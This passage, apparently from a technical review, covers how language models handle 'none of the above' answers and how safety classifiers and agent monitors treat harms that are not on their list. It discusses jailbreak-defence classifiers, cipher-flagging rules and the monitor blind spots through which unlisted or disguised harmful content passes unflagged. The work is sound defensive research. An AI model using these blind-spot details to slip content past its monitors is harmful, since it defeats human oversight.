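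A model may also fail to choose "none of the above" because it never knew the right answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, controlled for this by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They drew the questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and from a set of medical exams, then replaced the right answer with "none of the above". GPT-4o chose it about 60 percent of the time. The six other models chose it between 12 and 44 percent of the time, so they usually picked a wrong answer to questions they could reliably get right.

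### Both tests on 28 models

In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran both tests on 28 models. They first kept only the MMLU questions with a single definite answer, because removing the right answer can make another option defensible. For example, if the correct answer to a question about stages of development is "fetus" and that option is removed, "embryo" is a reasonable choice.

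The models averaged 73.8 percent on the ordinary questions, 35.0 percent when "none of the above" replaced the right answer, and 67.4 percent when it replaced a wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest when the right answer was missing, at 65.7 percent, compared with its 90.8 percent on ordinary questions and 85.2 percent when "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer. Forced matches were a much bigger problem for these models than false rejections.

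The second test was a little too easy, though, because replacing a wrong option with "none" leaves a model that avoids "none" with three options instead of four. Its chance of guessing correctly rises from 25 to 33 percent, which can hide some of the harm that adding "none" does elsewhere.

### Missing answers about videos

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, ran the first test on questions about videos. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 67 percent of the original questions correctly. After the team deleted the right answers, the model chose "none of the above" 18.2 percent of the time when it was listed first, 27.6 percent when second, 29.6 percent when third and 24.0 percent when last. The option's position affected how often the model chose it, but the model usually picked a wrong answer at every position.

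On a second set of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none" for 61 percent of the questions, GPT-4o for 31 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 28 percent. The difference between the two Gemini models suggests that ability varies a lot within one generation, so these figures are a poor guide to the largest chat models of late 2026. When the team neither offered "none" nor mentioned that the list might be wrong, no model objected to more than 2.4 percent of the questions. The team never offered "none" alongside the right answer, so some of the differences between models may reflect how readily each chooses "none".

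Most of the open-weight models did worse on questions about the timing and order of events. Qwen3-VL-8B chose "none" on only 2.3 percent of the questions that required reasoning about time. Wang, Lin and colleagues used a text-comparison model to measure how close each wrong option was in meaning to the deleted answer. The average similarity was 0.78 for questions about time and 0.66 for the others, so the wrong options on time questions were harder to tell from the deleted answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, choosing "none" more often on the time-reasoning questions (40 percent) than on the full set (34 percent).

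### Plausible wrong options

Other studies varied the wrong options directly. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) showed two models photographs of birds and dogs. Some options named the species or breed, while others only described the animal's appearance. In an easy version, the wrong options had nothing to do with dogs.

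| Options | Model | Accuracy without "none" | Accuracy with "none" added | Chose "none", right answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, described | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.9% | 64.1% | 3.2% |
| Birds, described | InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5% | 59.3% | 17.7% |
| Birds, named | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.1% | 75.0% | 20.0% |
| Birds, named | InternVL2.5-8B | 61.4% | 55.7% | 23.0% |
| Dogs, described | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.8% | 63.0% | 3.8% |
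| Dogs, described | InternVL2.5-8B | 57.5% | 48.8% | 33.5% |
| Dogs, named | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.3% | 76.3% | 11.3% |
| Dogs, named | InternVL2.5-8B | 59.3% | 50.7% | 32.5% |
| Dogs, unrelated options | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Dogs, unrelated options | InternVL2.5-8B | 100% | 94.7% | 100% |

When the correct answer was missing and the other options were unrelated, both models always chose "none of the above", so they were able to use the option correctly. When the other options were lookalikes, they usually chose one of those instead. Using names instead of descriptions helped Qwen2.5-VL, perhaps because a description such as "black body, yellow head" partly fits several birds while a species name fits only one. Names helped InternVL2.5 slightly on birds and not at all on dogs. In every test with lookalikes, InternVL2.5 correctly chose "none of the above" more often than Qwen2.5-VL,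 but adding that option also reduced its accuracy more on questions where the correct answer was listed.

The gap between easy and hard lists also appears in models from the autumn of 2026. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI. These "decision models" return a probability for each choice on a list instead of writing text. Munot deleted every correct choice and added "none of the above". Some lists contained random choices, and others contained the wrong options that came with the question. The table shows how often each model chose "none".

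| What the list contained | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random software tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random text passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages related to the question | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights | 37% | 7% | 17% |

One of the original questions asks which of two tennis players is older. Without the two passages that give their birth dates, the list still contains eight passages about tennis tournaments, most of which mention one of the players. The decision models handled lists like this fairly well.

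They did much worse on the legal lists, where the model reads the facts of a case and picks the articles that were violated. "None" is right only if the court found no violation of any listed article, so the model has to predict the verdict and also judge whether the articles are relevant. The court found at least one violation in 85 percent of the cases in the dataset, so guessing that there was one is usually right. The low figures therefore measure legal judgment as well as the ability to reject a list.

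These results give only a rough idea of false rejections. In a separate test, Munot gave the models lists of ten tools that included the right one and ended with "None". They picked the right tool between 67 and 80 percent of the time, so they wrongly chose "None" in at most a third of cases. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused without explanation to answer nearly half of the lists of random choices. Its percentages in the table cover only the lists it answered.

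### More rejections, but no better aim

Implausible options clearly make models reject the list more often. Testing whether they also make models better at noticing a missing answer requires lists with and without the correct answer, each with plausible and implausible wrong options. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, using 9,161 images of crops, weeds, pests and plant diseases. A revised version of the study covers eight recent open-weight models. Each question listed up to four classes, then "none of the above" and "I don't know", and the true class was missing from 30 percent of the lists. The wrong classes came either from the same dataset, such as other diseases of the same crop, or from other datasets, such as diseases of a different crop.

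The table shows how often five of the models chose "none" correctly, when the true class was missing, and incorrectly, when it was listed.

| Model | Plausible options, "none" right | Plausible options, "none" wrong | Implausible options, "none" right | Implausible options, "none" wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 62.4% | 29.5% | 76.0% | 42.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 45.5% | 15.4% | 62.3% | 28.0% |
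| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.1% | 16.2% | 57.2% | 25.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.2% | 32.5% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.7-35B | 49.6% | 25.3% | 41.3% | 25.7% |

When the true class was missing and the options were plausible, five of the eight models picked a wrong class more often than "none". Every model except MiniCPM-V-4.7 chose "none" more often with implausible options than with plausible ones, both when "none" was correct and when it was wrong. On 1,000 questions, switching from plausible to implausible options would raise Gemma-4-31B's correct "none" answers from about 137 to about 187, and its wrong ones from about 108 to about 196.

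Ranario and colleagues conclude that implausible options make the models more willing to reject a list but no more selective. The effect is much like lowering the threshold for "none", as described in the theory section. The easy lists in other studies may have had the same effect, so a high rejection rate on random options is weak evidence that a model can tell when the right answer is missing.

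Reporting a single accuracy figure hides this problem. If *r* is the share of questions whose true class is missing, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r \times \text{rate of correct "none" answers} + (1-r) \times \text{accuracy when the true class is listed}$$

Ministral-3-14B correctly chose "none" 66.5 percent of the time when the true class was missing and the listed options were implausible, but it picked the true class only 29.8 percent of the time when it was listed. By the formula, its accuracy would be about 33 percent if a tenth of the true classes were missing and 48 percent if half were. When Ranario and colleagues changed the share of missing classes, the measured scores changed by about as much as the formula predicts. The ranking of the best models also changed, although the models answered as before. Muse-Glimmer-30B would rank first with half of the true classes missing and fourth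 with a tenth missing.

A soup recipe is an easy "none" for a monitor because fraud, threat and malware are all implausible, as in a question whose options are unrelated to it. A ransom note in a crime novel is harder because it resembles a real threat, much as the wrong options in a question about lookalike birds resemble the right answer. A team that tests its "none" option only on recipes could find that it works almost perfectly and still get many false alarms on fiction.

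### Why models pick a wrong option

A multiple-choice exam tests whether a model can rank the options, but a model can rank them correctly and still assign several of them a high probability of being correct. Wang, Zhao and colleagues asked four open-weight models whether each option was correct, one at a time, and recorded the probability of the answer "yes". Among the options that the models accepted, the strongest wrong ones averaged 84 to 99 percent of the confidence of the right ones. Deleting the right answer therefore leaves a wrong option with nearly as much support, and "none of the above" needs a high score to beat it.

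In their video experiments, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that most of the probabilities the models assigned to "none" were close to zero, even though it was the right answer. The models were about as confident in their wrong choices as they had been on the original questions.

The likely reason is that models learn from exam questions, which nearly always list a right answer, so "none" is rarely correct in training. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest this explanation and cite Góral and colleagues, who found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made text models worse at detecting lists with no valid option. Neither finding isolates exam questions as the cause, but training on them would also explain why almost no model flagged a faulty list unless the prompt mentioned that possibility.

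Lack of knowledge explains part of the problem. In the video tests, after the correct answer was deleted, a model's odds of choosing "none" were 2.7 to 5.5 times as high on questions it had originally answered correctly as on the others. Even on the questions they had originally answered correctly, the models failed to choose "none" most of the time.

Tam and colleagues found that deleting the right answer hurt models' performance much less in college mathematics than in business ethics. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics question first and then see that it isn't listed, but in ethics it usually has to compare the options with each other, and one of them will always look best.

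The length of the options has a smaller effect. Atabuzzaman and colleagues found that models prefer long options to short ones, and "none of the above" is short. In their data, shortening the other options raised the rate of correct "none" answers in seven of eight comparisons, but never by more than 7 points, so length bias can explain only a little of the failure.

### Prompts, examples and reasoning

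The option's wording is the easiest thing to change. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini correctly chose "None of the above" 48 percent of the time, but "Answer not found" only 38 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 32 and 13 percent.

Designers can also leave "none" off the list of options and mention it in the instructions instead. On the story questions in *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed*, Claude 3 Opus detected 62 percent of the missing answers with the instruction, compared with 50 percent with the listed option. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, and Llama 3's fell from 43 percent to 4 percent. In the video tests, most models also did worse with the instruction than with the listed option.

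Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that some models did better when the prompt included sample questions whose right answer was "none of the above". On the MMLU questions, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "none" 49 percent of the time with the examples, up from 24 percent without them, and GPT-4o rose from 60 to 69 percent. Llama 2 13B fell from 17 to 7 percent. The team didn't repeat the test on questions that listed the right answer, so the examples may simply have made some models more likely to choose "none".

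Wang, Lin and colleagues asked two video models to check each option step by step before answering. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of correct "none" answers rose from 17 to 48 percent, and InternVL3.5-8B's rose from 14 to 26. But Qwen3-VL's average response grew from about 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 1,000, and its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0 to 63.9 percent. All 28 models that Tam and colleagues tested also reasoned step by step, yet when the correct answer was missing, they failed to notice about two thirds of the time on average.

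In the agricultural tests, the models rarely used a separate "I don't know" option, which could have taken the uncertain cases and left "none" for lists that lacked the true class. They used it about as often when the true class was listed as when it was missing. Without this option, Gemma-4-31B answered "none" more often, which raised its rate of correct "none" answers by 4.9 points and its rate of wrong ones by 5.6.

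Models also choose "none" when they can't tell which answer is right. Atabuzzaman and colleagues heavily blurred the bird and dog photographs but kept the correct answer among the options. InternVL2.5-8B chose "none" for 85 to 97 percent of the blurred photographs, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for only 5 to 10 percent. The team counts "none" as appropriate for an unreadable image, and it may be sensible, but in a monitor that answer would let the image through without an alarm. It would be better to send such images to a reviewer.

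### Training on questions with no right answer

Tam and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on questions in which "none of the above" was only sometimes correct, and compared it with a version trained only on ordinary questions. They used two training methods. One trained the model to imitate correct answers. The other, direct preference optimization, trained it to prefer the correct answer in pairs of correct and incorrect answers.

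| Questions | Ordinary training | Imitation | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no "none" added | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| "None" is the right answer | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| "None" is a wrong answer | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

Preference training raised accuracy by 29 points on questions where "none of the above" was the right answer and lowered it by 9 points where it was wrong. It therefore raises overall accuracy if the right answer is missing from more than about a quarter of the questions. Nearly all the messages a monitor checks fit no harm category, so the training would raise the monitor's overall accuracy. But accuracy would fall by 9 points on the messages that do fit a harm category.

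### Separate yes/no questions

An engineer can also ask a language model a separate yes/no question about each category and treat "no" to all of them as the null answer. This works only if the model reliably says "no" to wrong options. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested this on MMLU questions that each model always got right in multiple-choice form. GPT-4o accepted 95 percent of the right options but rejected only 73 percent of the wrong ones, and Llama 3 70B rejected only 42 percent of the wrong ones.

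If GPT-4o's errors were independent, it would reject three wrong options in a row about 39 percent of the time. It did better with a single list, choosing "none of the above" 60 percent of the time. Under the same assumption, it would reject ten wrong options in a row only 4 percent of the time. Exam writers choose tempting wrong options, so a monitor's task is often easier. If a model rejects each of ten harm categories for a soup recipe 99 percent of the time, it clears the recipe about 90 percent of the time, again assuming independent errors.

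Some versions of the method discard the null answer. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine* (2026) describes a procedure that asks a model whether each candidate answer is true and then rescales the probabilities of "true" so that they sum to one. Probabilities of 4, 2 and 2 percent would become 50, 25 and 25 percent, which forces a match even though the model rated all three answers as very unlikely to be true.

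Atabuzzaman and colleagues likewise took the option with the highest probability of "yes", however low. They did this to counter the preference for long options. On the described birds, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 27 to 63 percent when the right answer was shorter than the others. It fell from 65 to 58 percent when all the options were long, because the model could no longer compare them.

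The decision models of 2026 also had trouble with separate questions. Munot used lists with several right answers and checked whether a single cutoff could select every right answer and nothing else. Even with the best cutoff for each model and dataset, separate questions did worse than a list in eight of nine comparisons. For example, Jev's success rate on text passages fell from 62 percent with a list to 29 percent with separate questions.

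The wording of the question also affects the probabilities. For the question about the two tennis players, Munot asked whether each passage "supports the answer". All three models gave both birth-date passages a probability below 50 percent, so a cutoff at that level would have produced a false "none". When Munot asked whether each passage was needed, GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave the two passages 100 and 87 percent, but it also gave an irrelevant passage 80 percent. The best cutoff ranged from 5 to 63 percent across the nine combinations of model and dataset, so engineers who use separate questions have to set the cutoff for each model and task with labeled examples.

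## Experiments with content and safety classifiers

A team that trains its own safety classifier can choose the harmful and harmless examples and add labels for cases that fit neither group well. Researchers have tried describing harmless content in detail, adding a catch-all category for harmful content, adding a label for doubtful content, and training the classifier to detect when its list of harms is incomplete. These designs differ greatly in how they treat harms that nobody listed.

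### Writing down what is harmless

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe classifiers that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to bypass its safeguards. The team wrote a "constitution", which consists of a list of harmful topics and a list of harmless ones. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes naming common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The team turned the lists into training data in four steps:

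1. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests wrote requests covering the topics on both lists.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to each request.
3. Another model filtered out any refusals that had slipped in.
4. The team varied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques.

The harmless examples serve the same purpose as the negatives of a background class, but the engineers choose them by topic instead of using whatever harmless text they can collect.

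One classifier checks the user's input, and the other scores the model's answer as it appears and stops it if the score passes a threshold. The team chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false positives within fixed limits. For multi-turn conversations with a chatbot, for example, the limit was a 0.5 percent increase in the false positive rate.

When false alarms are limited, training on better harmless data can help a classifier catch more attacks. Suppose the limit is 5 false alarms per 1,000 harmless messages, so that the classifier can flag only messages that score above the sixth-highest of those 1,000. If it gives high scores to chemistry homework, that threshold might be 0.90, and if 55 out of 100 jailbreak attempts score higher, it catches 55. Training on harmless chemistry might lower the threshold to 0.40. If the attempts' scores stay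 the same and 85 of them are above 0.40, the classifier now catches 85.

Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of the harmless list by retraining the classifiers without the examples generated from it. Both versions were also trained on a fixed pool of other harmless requests and answers. Including the examples from the list improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40 percent. Both versions had the same limit on false positives, so moving a threshold can't explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from having more data, though, since they also found that classifiers improve with more training examples of the usual mix.

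The team then removed harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, one group at a time. Removing any group made the classifiers worse, especially the one that checks answers, and no single group mattered most for both.

The classifiers were meant to detect only chemical weapons, so examples in the third group, such as a plan for a bank robbery, counted as harmless in training. This design deliberately assigns such plans to the null category, where they go undetected unless another safeguard covers them.

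Hard negatives remained a problem even with the harmless list. The finished classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, the broad exam collection from the previous section, but 26 percent of those in GPQA, a much harder science exam. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. In preliminary experiments, the team also tried supposedly benign examples from a program that generates new attacks. Many were so close to the harmful topics that labeling them benign added noise to the training data, so the team left them out.

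### Near misses and ordinary requests

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, applies the same method to a classifier that checks user prompts for many kinds of harm. Its constitution has 29 policies for harmful content and 17 for harmless content, divided into 2,940 subcategories. The report distinguishes two causes of false alarms, with different data collected for each.

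| Kind of training example | Share of the data | Example | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 35% | A request for help with setting a building on fire | Teaches the classifier what to block |
| Near miss | 48% | A question about accelerants in a fire investigator's report | Prevents false alarms on topics close to a listed harm |
| Ordinary harmless | 17% | A request for a cooking recipe | Prevents false alarms on everyday messages |

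The near misses are hard negatives. For every harmful subcategory, the developers wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, law or medicine. If "accelerant" appears in both, the classifier can't decide from that word alone. The developers also applied the same disguises, such as role-play and unusual encodings, to harmful and harmless examples. They kept each pair together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so that the classifier couldn't score well just by recognizing a topic from training.

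The ordinary examples are not entirely easy either. Some use role-play or claims of authority, as many jailbreaks do, but ask for something innocent.

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports no experiment that removes either group of harmless examples, so it doesn't show how much each contributes or whether separating them helps. It does describe an early mistake. The developers translated only the harmful examples into other languages, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The formula for an ideal background class predicts this error because non-Latin script appeared only among the harmful examples.

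The developers then translated examples from both sides, which only partly solved the problem. In their multilingual evaluation, the small version of HaloGuard wrongly flagged 16 percent of safe prompts in the European and Semitic group, 63 percent in Southeast Asian languages and 69 percent in Indic languages. The developers attribute the higher rates to thin safety coverage in those languages. But near misses made up 55 percent of the Indic training data, a larger share than in any other language group, so increasing their share isn't enough.

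On seven English benchmarks, the small version wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones, on average. Its average F1 score was 90.9. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{harmful inputs caught}}{2 \times \text{harmful inputs caught} + \text{false alarms} + \text{harmful inputs missed}}$$

F1 has a maximum of 1, which most reports write as 100. The formula leaves out harmless messages that were correctly passed, so the score depends heavily on the share of test inputs that are harmful. With the same error rates, a monitor that handled 10,000 messages, 10 of them harmful, would catch 9 and raise about 430 false alarms, for an F1 of 4 out of 100. Ordinary traffic is probably easier than these benchmarks, so the real false alarm rate may well be lower, but a benchmark score near 91 is a poor guide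 to how many of a monitor's alarms will be real.

### A catch-all on the harmful side

A catch-all such as "Other" in Aegis 2.0 provides a label for new kinds of harm, which a longer list of harmless categories does not. Ghosh and colleagues say "Other" revealed at least nine more categories, including copyright, manipulation, unauthorized advice and high-risk government decisions.

The team describes the new categories as "sparse", and malware was among the least common labels in the dataset. This would be expected if the core list already covered the common harms, but it also limits what a classifier can learn about the new categories. Malware was much more prominent in the test set of WildGuard, another safety dataset, so the frequency of a harm can vary greatly between datasets.

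Ghosh and colleagues tested whether naming the nine new categories helped a classifier judge whether content was harmful. They trained one classifier with the categories merged into "Other" and another with each listed separately, using the same examples and the same safe or unsafe labels for both. They then repeated the comparison after adding 5,200 examples in which a model refuses a request. The table gives F1 scores.

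| Test | Merged into "Other" | Named separately | Merged, with refusals added | Named, with refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation, prompts | 78.9 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 81.6 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| WildGuard, responses | 75.3 | 77.1 | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| XSTest, responses | 78.9 | 84.7 | 88.6 | 88.3 |
| Average | 78.7 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 80.8 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a more detailed list makes the classifier better at separating safe content from unsafe. Their first comparison supports this, with an average gain of 1.6 points, but most of the gain comes from XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models are overcautious. After the team added the refusals, the classifier with the merged category did slightly better on average.

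A refusal is a hard negative for a classifier that checks responses, because the conversation is about something harmful but the answer is safe. Adding refusals raised the merged classifier's XSTest score by almost 10 points, more than naming the categories did. For telling safe from unsafe content, better examples of harmless content seem to matter more than splitting up "Other". The names are still useful for tasks such as telling a user why the system blocked a request or sending malware cases to a security team.

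HaloGuard's constitution also has a catch-all policy, called "general", on its harmful side, but its developers report no separate results for it. They had to invent training examples for it, as for every other policy, which is harder for a category with no defined content. The people who used "Other" in Aegis 2.0 could recognize harms they had never seen listed, but a classifier trained on "Other" learns from the harms those people found, so it may still miss a new kind.

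### A label for doubtful content

People also disagree about where harm begins. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors against their own constitution. They decided that the benchmark was wrong in 77 percent of the cases where HaloGuard had apparently missed harmful content, but in only 3 percent of its false alarms. One benchmark, for example, had labeled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. After these corrections, the small version's miss rate fell from 9.5 to 3.1 percent. But the developers both wrote the rules and judged the cases, and an operator who wants to block such jokes would still count them as misses.

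A middle label, such as "Needs Caution" in Aegis 2.0, lets the operator decide how to treat doubtful cases. "Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-labeled examples, or 13 percent. Counting these examples as unsafe would raise the unsafe share of the dataset from 52 to 65 percent.

Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a chat assistant for gamers could allow dark humor while one for business users blocks it. However, they trained only permissive classifiers, which counted every "Needs Caution" example as safe, and left the stricter version to future work.

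The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, measured both options in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Its safety classifier labels content safe, unsafe or "controversial", which means that the harm depends on context or that different applications would disagree. Few examples had this label to begin with, so the team created more:

1. It divided the training data into two halves.
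2. On each half, it trained a strict classifier and a lenient one by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Each pair of classifiers labeled the half that it had not trained on.
4. If the strict and lenient classifiers disagreed, the example became "controversial".

The label therefore covers content between two decision boundaries, much like the middle band in Chow's rule. But an automatic system that can't send this content to a reviewer has to treat it as either safe or unsafe.

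The next table gives F1 scores for the 4-billion-parameter version on prompts from seven benchmarks. The Qwen Team also trained a version with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

| Benchmark | No middle label | "Controversial" counted as unsafe | "Controversial" counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
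| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuard | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

Counting controversial content as safe instead of unsafe raised the ToxicChat score by almost 15 points and lowered the Aegis score by almost 16, although the classifier's output was the same in both cases. The Qwen Team attributes the difference to the benchmarks' policies, since ToxicChat's annotators were much more permissive than Aegis's.

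Using either setting on every benchmark gives no average gain over the classifier without a middle label. Using the better setting for each benchmark raises the average to 89.4. The middle label therefore helps operators who know their own policy and choose the setting that fits it. It may help no more than an adjustable threshold would, since the comparison doesn't test a two-label classifier with its threshold tuned for each benchmark.

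A permissive setting can also affect some languages much more than others. On RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 92.1 in English when controversial content counted as unsafe and 74.8 when it counted as safe. In Arabic, the score fell from 88.4 to 43.5. Counting controversial content as safe can only remove alarms, so the lower scores must come from missed toxic prompts. An operator who tested the permissive setting only in English would badly underestimate how many toxic prompts it misses in Arabic.

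The choice of setting also affects comparisons between products. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average F1 of 90.9 for the small HaloGuard and 86.2 for the largest Qwen3Guard model, using Qwen3Guard's strict setting throughout. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives that model an average of 90.0 when the better setting is used for each benchmark. On ToxicChat, this change reduces HaloGuard's lead from 14.6 points to 0.7. Choosing the setting after seeing the results favors Qwen3Guard, so the fair gap probably lies in between. HaloGuard's results are still impressive for its size, since it has a tenth as many parameters as the largest Qwen3Guard model.

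*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently compared 33 safety systems from 17 developers but left borderline content out of its moderation tests. A system could therefore do well on those tests and still handle borderline content badly.

### Noticing that the list is incomplete

Clearly harmful content can fall outside every category on a classifier's list. In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for text and images to recognize such cases. After classifying content as unsafe, it checks whether any listed category fits. If none does, it proposes a name for the harm.

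To train the classifier, the researchers put the list of categories in the prompt and randomly deleted some of them. If the right category was still there, the classifier had to pick it. Otherwise, it had to report that no category fitted and suggest one. It earned half a point for correctly judging whether the list contained a fitting category, and up to another half point for picking the right category or suggesting a good name. The researchers scored names by comparing them with a bank of synonyms, so "fraudulent operations" could earn credit when the deleted category was "fraud and scams".

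The test hid half of the categories, similar to the tests in the previous section in which researchers deleted the right answer and offered "none of the above". The table covers four existing category lists. The detection columns give F1 scores for recognizing that no listed category fits, and the naming columns give the score for the suggested name, from 0 to 100.

| Category list | Detection, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Detection, GPT-4o mini | Detection, ProGuard-7B | Naming, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Naming, ProGuard-7B |
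|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 31.8 | 35.7 | 63.6 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 27.5 | 33.9 | 67.9 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| BeaverTails-V | 43.2 | 51.1 | 63.1 | 4.9 | 16.0 |
| LlavaGuard | 19.4 | 57.1 | 66.9 | 13.3 | 6.0 |

The two general-purpose models, both now far behind the best, often forced unsafe content into one of the remaining categories. ProGuard did this less often, but its scores should be compared with those of a trivial classifier. If hiding half the categories leaves half the examples without a fitting one, a classifier that always answers "no category fits" would be right half the time and miss none of those examples, for an F1 of 67. ProGuard-7B scored between 57 and 68 across all seven test sets, so its scores don't show that it can tell a complete list from an incomplete one. Showing that would also require measuring how often it rejects a list that contains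 the right category.

Naming was harder. ProGuard-7B beat Gemini on two of the four lists and lost to it on the other two, while GPT-4o mini scored below 9 on all four. The scoring rule seems valid, since human experts who compared pairs of suggested names agreed with it more than 80 percent of the time.

Yu and colleagues hid categories by deleting their names from the prompt, but ProGuard's training data included many of the same kinds of content. All the test content was also unsafe, so the detection scores don't measure ProGuard's earlier decision about whether content is harmful. ProGuard-7B's F1 for that decision was 83 on prompts from Aegis 2.0. When it classifies a harmful prompt as safe, it doesn't go on to choose a category.

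### Where an unlisted harm goes

If someone sent a guide to poisoning a reservoir to the monitor from the earlier example, which looks for fraud, threats and malware, the four designs would handle the guide differently.

| Design | Where the guide goes | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmless list | A listed harm or the null category | Whether the guide reads more like the harmful examples or the harmless ones |
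| Catch-all for harmful content | "Other", with an alarm | Whether the classifier recognizes the guide as harmful without a specific category |
| Middle label | "Controversial", if the classifier has doubts | Whether the operator counts that label as unsafe |
| Check for a missing category | A new category, such as "poisoning", with an alarm | Whether the classifier first judges the guide unsafe |

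A detailed harmless list offers the least protection here. It sharpens the boundary around the harms designers thought of, but it can make the classifier label a new harm as harmless. If the harmless examples include many questions about water treatment, for instance, the guide may look more like them than like fraud. HaloGuard is a real example. Its developers defined harm as a request for dangerous or forbidden help, so a plain insult scores near zero. They plan to cover insults in a later release, but until then the classifier passes them by design.

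Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", helps only if the classifier is unsure, so it suits disputes about known harms better than new kinds of harm. Qwen3Guard learned the label from examples on which a strict and a lenient classifier disagreed, and both had learned from the same kinds of data. If neither had seen anything like the guide, both might have labeled it safe.

A catch-all and a check for missing categories both let the classifier raise an alarm about harmful content that fits no listed category. The catch-all is simpler and doesn't require the classifier to name the missing category correctly. A suggested name could help a reviewer sort alarms, although ProGuard's low naming scores suggest that the reviewer would often have to correct it. Both designs rely on the classifier's general sense of harm, which comes partly from its safety training and partly from the underlying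 language model.

A model's general sense of harm can conflict with a narrow task. Sharma and colleagues got better classifiers by starting from a model without safety training, probably because a model trained to avoid harm may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, while their constitution covered only chemical weapons. A catch-all category needs that broad suspicion, even though it made the narrow classifier worse.

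Designers can also decide in advance how to handle content that the classifier doesn't understand. Anthropic prompted its input classifier to flag any conversation too obscured to read, so that somebody could investigate, and to raise an alarm whenever a user tried to teach the model a cipher, whatever the hidden message said. These rules act as a catch-all for disguised content, so nobody has to predict what harm it might contain, but they don't cover harmful content written in plain English.

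A classifier that reads its categories from a prompt can look for a newly identified harm without retraining. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with artificial examples from four categories that were not in the training list. Adding training dialogues in which a chatbot had to follow rules about which topics it could discuss raised the F1 scores from 72 to 75 for financial advice, 88 to 89 for legal advice, 90 to 94 for medical advice, and 70 to 77 for requests for sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. Learning to apply written rules in general apparently helped the classifier apply new ones.

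This shortens the time between discovering a harm and detecting it, but somebody has to discover it first. The annotators of Aegis 2.0 could discover new harms because they read every example, including those that a classifier would have passed. Reviewers of a deployed monitor usually see only the alarms. If the monitor puts the reservoir guide in the null category, nobody will describe it under "Other" or add it to the list.

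## Measurements from deployed safety classifiers and agent monitors

Operators of a deployed monitor can measure its false alarms on real traffic, but they learn of a miss only if somebody notices it. In 2026 Anthropic published figures for two deployed classifiers, one that screens questions about biology and one that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. It reported a miss rate only for the coding agent classifier.

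### Redrawing the harmless side of a biology classifier

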